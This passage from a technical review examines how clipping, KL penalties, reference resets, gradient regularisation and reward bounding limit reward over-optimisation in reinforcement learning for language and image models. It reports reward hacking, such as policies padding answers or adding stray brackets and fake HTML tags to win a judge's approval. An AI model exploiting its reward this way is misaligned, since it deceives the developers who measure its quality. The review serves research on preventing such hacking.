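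Reinforcement learning with clipping reduced the Llama-3-8B model's average on six general benchmarks from 0.603 to 0.531, while training with the quadratic penalty reduced it to 0.577. The difference was clearest on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning, where the score fell from 0.584 to 0.435 with clipping and to 0.542 with the penalty. On GSM8K, however, the score improved under both methods, slightly more with clipping.

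The results were similar for the image models. Training SD3.5-M with the original method to write correct text lowered its score for objects, colours and positions from 0.63 to 0.52. With the corrected method, the score was 0.65.

In both comparisons, a tighter limit around the old policy came with less damage to performance on other tasks. This fits the argument that a policy that drifts less keeps more of its earlier behaviour on new prompts, but it doesn't show that clipping protects against evaluation shift in general. The Llama comparison replaced clipping with a stricter limit, and the image comparison also changed the learning rate. Both also started with models that already performed reasonably well on the other tasks, so there was good behaviour to preserve.

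### Does clipping favour what the model already does?

Clipping could also bias learning independently of the reward model. A series of experiments with random rewards tests this. If a coin toss decides whether an answer earns a reward, the reward contains no information about the answer, so it adds nothing to the expected policy gradient, for the same reason that a baseline doesn't. Yet researchers have found that some language models get better at mathematics when trained this way.

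*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a disagreement about what causes the gains from training on random rewards. Shao and colleagues conjectured that clipping in GRPO favours behaviour that the model already produces with high probability. Chen and colleagues replied that this bias does not explain the gains. They argued that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by chance, so training on random rewards harms it less.

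The clipping rule could produce such a bias. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.9 is 1.08, which it can never reach, so clipping never stops an upward push. A downward push has no effect once the probability falls below 0.72. Random rewards push in both directions equally often, but clipping cancels some of the downward pushes, so over many batches the token could drift towards certainty. A token with a probability of 0.01 can reach both limits (0.008 and 0.012), so this imbalance doesn't arise.

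If the bias is large enough, it could make a policy that already usually pads its answers more likely to do so, even if padding did not affect the reward model's score.

Mao and colleagues argue that neither explanation is complete. They took two versions of the language model OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, when the developers had begun adding more carefully chosen data. They trained both versions on the same stored answers with the same random rewards, in 16 runs each.

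| Source of the stored answers | Average gain, earlier version | Average gain, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 0.6 points | 4.5 points |
| Later version | 2.9 points | 13.7 points |

The later version gained more in both cases, so the quality of the answers can't be the whole explanation. The result doesn't rule out clipping, because the bias depends on how much probability a model gives to each token, and the two versions may differ in this. Other evidence suggests that clipping isn't the main cause. Mao and colleagues found a similar ordering across successive versions of the model when they used a form of supervised fine-tuning with the numbers hidden, and supervised fine-tuning has no ratio to clip.

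A further experiment replaced the mathematics questions with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, one version of OLMo-2 rose from 20.5 per cent accuracy to 68.5 per cent in its best run. Without that instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The random rewards seem to have brought out an ability the model already had, but only when the prompt included the instruction.

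A policy's benchmark score can rise during training for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward. A higher score after a change in clipping is therefore weak evidence that the policy is exploiting the reward less, unless the researchers also measure the exploit directly, as *ODIN* does with response length.

### Why the results can all be right

The results of the four studies seem to conflict on whether clipping helps, does nothing or harms. Much of the conflict comes from differences in how often clipping acted and what the researchers held equal.

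| Study | When clipping acted | What the comparison held equal | Measure of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ODIN* | Never with the smallest batch, possible with the others | Length of answers | GPT-4 |
| Ahmadian and colleagues, clipping test | On less than 5% of the loss | Training steps | None besides the training reward |
| Wang, Liang and colleagues | Never at the upper limit before the correction, at both limits after it | Training steps, with nearly equal proxy scores | Three image-quality models and human judges |
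| Çağatan and colleagues, RLHF | More often as the clipped run went on | Training recipe | Benchmarks, one of them corrected for length |

Removing clipping changed little in the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, as would be expected, because it rarely took effect there. In the image models, clipping never took effect, and fixing it made a large difference. Both results are consistent with clipping being useful in some systems and irrelevant in others.

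How often clipping acts depends largely on how heavily developers use each batch. Çağatan and colleagues varied this systematically in mathematics experiments across 80 models. With one pass over the data and one gradient step per batch, clipping and the quadratic penalty are the same method. As the number of passes increased, clipping acted more often, yet training became unstable at around eight passes and had collapsed by 16 in most configurations. Splitting each batch into as many as eight groups did not cause a collapse by itself, because each step still used answers the optimiser had not seen, but it could when combined with four passes over the data.

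Clipping may make no difference when a team takes only one or two steps per batch. A team that reuses its data heavily needs some limit on its policy updates, and clipping may not be enough. Those experiments rewarded correct answers, so the collapses show instability, but reward hacking may not follow the same pattern.

The result can also depend on whether experimenters compare runs at the same number of steps or at the same proxy reward. A method that raises the proxy reward more slowly will look safer after the same number of steps, even if it eventually leads to the same policies. Comparing runs at the same proxy reward removes this advantage. Any remaining difference means that the restraint changed which responses the policy learned on the way to that reward.

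In the three-response example, holding every ratio strictly between 0.8 and 1.2 gave a peak true reward of 0.88, at an expected proxy reward of about 0.97. Without a binding limit, the policy reached the same proxy reward after 38 steps, when its true reward was only 0.17. A working limit could therefore produce a gain at equal proxy reward, like the one in the image experiments.

The gain from the limit depends on where the two runs are stopped. If both runs in the example continue until the proxy reward is close to 2, the true reward is about −2.2 without the limit and −2.0 with it.

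## Restraints on total drift and on the reward itself

Standard PPO for chat models combines clipping with a KL penalty. The penalty limits the total change in the policy over a run and clipping does not, so some of the protection people credit to clipping may come from the penalty.

Standard PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward model's score, so it becomes part of the advantage, while some implementations of GRPO add it to the loss as a separate term. The placement matters when a token is clipped. Suppose "Historically" still has a positive advantage after the subtraction and its ratio has reached 1.3. Clipping then removes the token's whole gradient, including the penalty's share. A penalty in the loss would still push the token's probability back towards its value under the reference policy.

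### Whether the KL penalty does more than stop training early

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the classic measurements. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold scorer and had it label 100,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these comparisons, then ran PPO against each proxy. They used human demonstrations to train the starting policies but not the reward models, so the results concern reward models trained on preferences, under distribution shift caused by the policy.

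With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model. The score peaks at $\ln d = a/b - 1$ and is back at its starting level at $\ln d = a/b$. So if the formula holds that far, a policy loses everything it gained once its KL divergence is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times the divergence at the peak. Without a penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, which means that $d$ grew steadily. On this formula, smaller steps would postpone the peak without raising it.

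Gao, Schulman and Hilton then varied the KL penalty. At any given KL divergence, penalised runs had a higher proxy score than unpenalised ones but no measurably higher gold score. The penalty made the gold score level off sooner, as early stopping would have. The wider gap between proxy and gold scores may arise because the penalty discourages drift that doesn't raise the proxy score, leaving more of the divergence for changes that do. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters, and one of them expressed less confidence in it for that reason in an online discussion of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

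In the same paper, Gao, Schulman and Hilton describe PPO's objective as an implicit penalty for leaving the old policy, which also slows drift from the starting policy. This indirect effect appeared to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they say they do not know why. Every reinforcement learning run used PPO, mostly with default settings, so the experiments cannot show how much over-optimisation there would have been without clipping.

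Over-optimisation does not depend on PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits over-optimisation in methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. It used win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of the gold score. Adding a length correction changed the trade-off between KL divergence and win rate but did not stop over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

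A more recent comparison suggests that the penalty can improve results beyond what early stopping achieves. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on general instructions, using reward models fitted to GPT-4.1 Nano's preferences. They stopped every run early based on its win rate during training. The 3-billion-parameter model's win rate on test prompts was 44.2 per cent without a penalty and 52.8 per cent with one. If the penalty had the same effect as early stopping, the unpenalised run should have done about as well. However, they tried several penalty strengths and kept the best, so the penalised method had more chances to produce a good run.

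How much the penalty helps also depends on the quality of the reward. In a second set of runs, the models solved school mathematics problems from GSM8K. One reward came from rules that checked the answer and its format. The other replaced the answer check with a small language model that judged the answer and could see the correct one. The table gives true accuracy on test problems.

| Source of the reward | Policy size | No penalty | KL penalty |
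|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 0.5 billion | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Rules | 1.5 billion | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the reward came from rules, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about 8 points. When it came from the judge, the penalty kept the larger policy useful, while training without it ruined the model. Unpenalised policies had learned to get undeservedly high scores from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags. All these runs took one gradient step per batch, so clipping could not have contributed to the results.

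A small KL divergence isn't a reliable sign that little hacking has occurred. Picking the best of $n$ answers produces a divergence of $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, which is only 5.9 for the best of 1,000. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that PPO needed a far larger divergence than best-of-$n$ to optimise, or over-optimise, by the same amount. They point out that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially while keeping the KL divergence small.

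### When a large error costs almost no divergence

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove how far this can go in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Their argument concerns the tail of the reward model's error, meaning how quickly very large errors become rare. If the error is light-tailed, the probability that it exceeds $t$ falls at least as fast as some exponential, such as $e^{-t}$, as $t$ grows, and if it is heavy-tailed, that probability falls more slowly than any exponential.

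1. Write the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. If the error is heavy-tailed on the starting policy's answers and the true reward is light-tailed, the proxy is heavy-tailed too.
2. Pick a very high score $t$. Change the policy so that it gives an answer scoring above $t$ with probability $c/t$, and otherwise leave it alone. The average proxy reward rises by about $c$ or more.
3. The change costs a KL divergence of roughly $\frac{c}{t}\ln\frac{c/t}{q(t)}$, where $q(t)$ is the starting policy's probability of scoring above $t$. With a heavy tail, this cost shrinks to zero as $t$ grows.
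4. When the divergence from the starting policy approaches zero, the average of a light-tailed true reward can't rise above its starting level in the limit.

Therefore, for any $c$, however large, some policy gains $c$ in proxy reward with almost no divergence and no gain in quality. The next table shows the divergence needed to raise the average score by at least 10, with $q(t) = 1/t^3$ as the heavy tail and $q(t) = e^{-t}$ as the light tail.

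| Score $t$ | How often the policy exceeds it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10 million | 0.0001% | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow under an ordinary KL penalty. They also prove that weakening the penalty raises the true reward without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit. But they acknowledge that the independence assumption seems to fail in practice. It fails in the three-response example, where the only overrated response is also the worst one. The scores in that example never exceed 3, so no tail is heavy, but the true reward still falls to nearly −5.

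To see which case applies to real systems, Kwa and colleagues examined two open preference-trained reward models, one built on Pythia-1.4B and the other Starling-7B-alpha. The Pythia model's scores on random text and Starling's scores on 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked close to a normal distribution, which is light-tailed. Starling's scores on random text were harder to classify. A direct search for high-scoring strings found none worth exploiting in this way. Using the best string in 1 per cent of answers would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

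A reward learned from demonstrations should also have a light tail if its classifier is perfect. The log-odds reward for an answer is then the logarithm of a ratio, the answer's frequency among demonstrators divided by its frequency under the policy. That ratio averages exactly 1 over the policy's answers, so the reward can exceed $t$ on at most a fraction $e^{-t}$ of them. This bound is guaranteed only for the policy that supplied the negative examples, and a trained classifier's errors can break it.

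### Why chi-squared divergence gives a guarantee

*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from the correlation $r$ between the proxy reward and the true reward on the reference policy's behaviour. Its measure of drift is the chi-squared divergence,

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\left[\left(\frac{\mu_{\text{policy}}}{\mu_{\text{ref}}} - 1\right)^2\right],$$

where $\mu$ is how often a policy visits a state and takes a given action there.

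This leads to a guarantee about the true reward. Split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it. When the policy changes, the average of the remainder can grow by no more than its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. If $\Delta$ is the change in average reward since the reference policy and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation on the reference policy's behaviour, then

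$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left[\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right].$$

If the proxy gain exceeds the last term, the true reward must have improved. In the three-response example, $r$ is 0.86 under the starting policy. The run from the earlier table looks like this.

| Steps | Share of exploit | KL divergence | Chi-squared | Guaranteed true reward | Actual true reward |
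|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3% | 0.14 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 40 | 12.2% | 0.87 | 15.4 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| 60 | 54.7% | 3.4 | 299 | −2.58 | −2.33 |

Between steps 20 and 60, the KL divergence grows about 24-fold and chi-squared about 730-fold. Squaring the ratio makes chi-squared rise sharply when a very rare response becomes common, which is how this policy goes wrong. The heavy-tailed example shows the same contrast. As $t$ rises from 1,000 to 10 million, the KL cost almost disappears, while chi-squared grows from about 100,000 to a billion. (With a tail so heavy that the variance is infinite, the correlation $r$ doesn't exist and the guarantee lapses.)

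Laidlaw and colleagues compare visited states because a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective, as Kwa and colleagues report. Suppose a robot can go through a door at the start of a 1,000-step episode. The reference policy does so once in a thousand episodes, and the new policy always does. The KL divergence at the door is $\ln 1000$, about 6.9, but averaged over the episode's actions it is only 0.007. Yet the robot now spends nearly all its time in a room the reference policy almost never entered. This matters less for a chat model, because the per-token divergences add up to the divergence for the whole answer. Comparing states doesn't remove the weakness of KL itself, and Kwa and colleagues say their result also applies to a KL penalty on states.

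The inequality holds whether the proxy comes from comparisons or demonstrations. To use it, a developer must estimate $r$, which requires true scores for some of the reference policy's answers. A sample of 1,000 answers would often miss the exploit and make the correlation look perfect. The guarantee covers only the prompts on which the developer measures $r$ and $\chi^2$, so it does not extend to evaluation shift.

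### When staying near the reference preserves its mistakes

A KL penalty can also prevent training from correcting a fault. Suppose a checker accepts the right answer to a problem and one wrong answer, and rewards them equally. The KL-penalised optimum multiplies both probabilities by the same factor. If the reference policy gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the accepted wrong one 5 per cent, their ratio stays at 8 to 1 for every penalty strength. With $\beta = 0.3$, the shares become 85 and 11 per cent. As the penalty approaches zero, accuracy approaches 89 per cent but can't exceed it.

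Real networks can do better because they share weights across prompts. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a transformer with about 100,000 parameters on 64 multiplication problems, few enough that they could compute the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, their checker accepted the right answer and one planted wrong answer. They varied how many problems shared the same planted answer.

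If the checker accepts a wrong answer on only one problem, it penalises that answer on the other 63. Training on those problems makes the answer less likely everywhere, including on the problem where it earns a reward. Without a KL penalty, training therefore cut the share of wrong answers among accepted ones by 10.4 percentage points, and accuracy reached 0.978. When the penalty coefficient was raised to 0.3, the share returned to the starting model's level and accuracy fell to 0.821, averaged over ten runs.

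That result applies to wrong answers that earn a reward on a single problem. When all 64 problems accepted the same wrong answer, none penalised it. Training with GRPO without clipping or a KL penalty raised that answer's share by 66 percentage points, and staying near the starting model would have been far better. Li, Pandey and Chen conclude that the KL penalty helps only when the starting model's mix of right and wrong accepted answers is better than the mix training would reach.

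They used a checker with planted errors, not a learned reward model, and measured accuracy on the training problems themselves. Their mechanism could still matter for learned rewards. A reward model that overrates padding on nearly every prompt resembles the shared error, while one that overrates a single false statement about eggs resembles the isolated one. A learned reward can also score an exploit above a good answer, in which case the KL-penalised optimum shifts the ratio of their probabilities towards the exploit instead of preserving it.

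### Why resetting the reference can help

Resetting the reference policy to the current one weakens a KL penalty, and in the idealised calculation this leads the policy to the exploit. Yet resets accounted for most of the gain in the 2025 experiments on off-policy corrected reward modelling. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues tested resets more thoroughly on summaries of Reddit posts. Their gold scorer, an 8-billion-parameter reward model, labelled the comparisons and judged the final summaries. The table gives win rates against reference summaries for GRPO with a KL penalty.

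| Policy | Fixed reference | Reference resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets appear to do more than weaken the penalty. In theory, five stages with a penalty coefficient of $\beta = 0.3$ have the same optimum as one stage with $\beta = 0.06$. When Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues compared these two settings on the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the proxy rewards were similar at the point where they should match in theory, but the gold reward was much higher with resets. No fixed coefficient they tried did as well as the resets. Lowering the coefficient in stages while keeping the original reference helped, but not as much.

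The formula for the optimum, which relies on assumptions that real networks don't meet, therefore predicted the proxy reward fairly well but missed a large difference in true reward. At the same KL divergence, the policies trained with resets also had higher gold scores, which conflicts with the idea that the gold score depends only on KL divergence.

In their explanation, the gradient became large at the start of each stage and the reward rose quickly. After the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank over many further steps, and the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current answers. The next stage then began from a policy whose answers the reward model scored accurately. Longer stages generally worked better but took more computation, so most runs reset the reference every 200 gradient steps.

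### Gradient regularisation

This explanation suggests penalising large gradients directly. Suppose two answers about boiling eggs are identical except for a stray bracket. Their true rewards should be nearly equal, so if the reward model scores them very differently, at least one score is wrong. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues argue that reward hacking often exploits narrow peaks, where a tiny change in the answer causes a large change in the score.

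They prove a lower bound on the resulting error. Call two answers close if they lie within a distance $\delta$, and suppose that the true rewards of close answers differ by at most $L\delta$. If $P$ is the probability that two answers from the policy are close but have proxy rewards more than $K$ apart, with $K > L\delta$, then the reward model's training loss on the policy's answers exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

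$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2 P,$$

where $\sigma$ is the function that turns a difference in scores into a preference probability. With $L\delta = 0.2$ and $K = 2$, the factor in front of $P$ is about 0.22.

To steer training away from narrow peaks, they maximise

$$J - \gamma\,\|\nabla J\|^2,$$

where $J$ is the expected proxy reward and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the regularisation. The gradient is zero at the exact top of any peak, so the extra term has its effect on the way up, where a narrow peak has steeper sides than a broad one of the same height. In practice, the software computes the gradient, shifts the weights slightly along it, computes a second gradient there from the same answers, and uses the difference between the two to correct the update. The method has no term for distance from the old policy or the reference policy.

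The next table gives the win rates from the instruction-following experiment described earlier, with the best strength found for each kind of regularisation.

| Method | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No regularisation | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
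| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every model size, though only narrowly for the smaller two. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues then repeated the procedure twice for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, including the training of the reward model. Resets did better with the most accurate of the three reward models, by 42.4 per cent to 40.2. Gradient regularisation did better with the other two, by 28.3 per cent to 22.3 and by 29.2 to 27.1. Gradient regularisation seems most useful when the reward model is weak, although three runs are too few to establish a pattern.

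On the school mathematics problems, gradient regularisation gave the best accuracy with both kinds of reward. With the language-model judge, the smaller policy reached 41.0 per cent with gradient regularisation and 24.2 per cent with a KL penalty. The larger policy reached 67.8 and 55.5 per cent, respectively.

The theory behind these results assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model chooses from a fixed set of tokens. The method also doesn't protect against a reward model that is wrong over a broad region, and Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues warn that it might even favour such errors. They saw no such case in their experiments, but a bias towards length could be an example. If every extra paragraph adds a little to the score, similar answers get similar scores and the error has no narrow peak. A reward learned from demonstrations could be wrong in the same way if it favours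 the demonstrators' general style. The experiments didn't test such a reward, since they used preference-trained reward models, rules and a judge. Their test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, so they measured policy-induced shift but not evaluation shift.

### Changing the reward

A developer can also limit the reward from an exploit. Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out their heavy-tailed failure. The bound has to apply to each answer's score, because if only the average over answers is bounded, a policy can still raise that average with rare, enormous scores.

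Bounding the reward doesn't rule out ordinary hacking, and the effect depends on where the bound is set. The next table applies three bounds to the three-response example. The sigmoid version subtracts the good response's score from each score, then maps the result to between 0 and 1. "Best true reward" is the highest value along the path of KL-penalised optima.

| Reward used in training | Plain | Good | Exploit | Best true reward | True reward as the KL penalty vanishes |
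|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0.47 | −5 |
| Centred sigmoid | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.52 | −5 |
| Capped at 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.66 | −5 |
| Capped at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two bounds reduce the exploit's advantage, but the exploit still scores highest, so the policy eventually reaches it. A cap at 1 removes the advantage, and the exploit stays 299 times rarer than the good response. But a response truly worth 3 would also score 1, so the policy would have no reason to prefer it. Choosing the right cap therefore requires knowing roughly what a good answer scores.

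For a reward learned from demonstrations, the classifier's probability $D$ is already a bounded version of the log-odds reward. In the egg example, the essay scores highest on both, so with $D$ as a frozen reward the policy would still drift towards essays, but more slowly.

Another option is to combine several reward models, for example by taking the lowest score any of them gives or by averaging their weights into one network. Suppose three models score an exploit at 3, 0.5 and −1, and a good answer at about 1. The exploit's lowest score is −1, so it ranks below the good answer. If all three overrate the exploit, its lowest score is still too high. Gao, Schulman and Hilton mention substantial correlation between reward models as a reason their synthetic results might not carry over to human judgements. The same correlation would weaken an ensemble. For example, several classifiers trained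 on the same demonstrations could all learn to recognise the writers' punctuation.

An information bottleneck limits how much information about an answer a single reward model can pass to its scoring layer, so that training favours what predicts the labels and discards the rest. This should remove features unrelated to people's choices. It is less likely to remove length from a preference-trained model, or style from a demonstration-trained one, because those features predict the labels.

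More direct evidence supports using better data and larger reward models. When Gao, Schulman and Hilton enlarged the reward model, $a$ in their formula stayed about the same and $b$ fell. With $a = 1$, for example, lowering $b$ from 0.4 to 0.3 would raise the peak gold score from 1.8 to 3.1 and move the peak from a KL divergence of 20 to 106. More comparisons also raised gold scores and reduced over-optimisation, but four passes over the same comparisons worked no better than one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.
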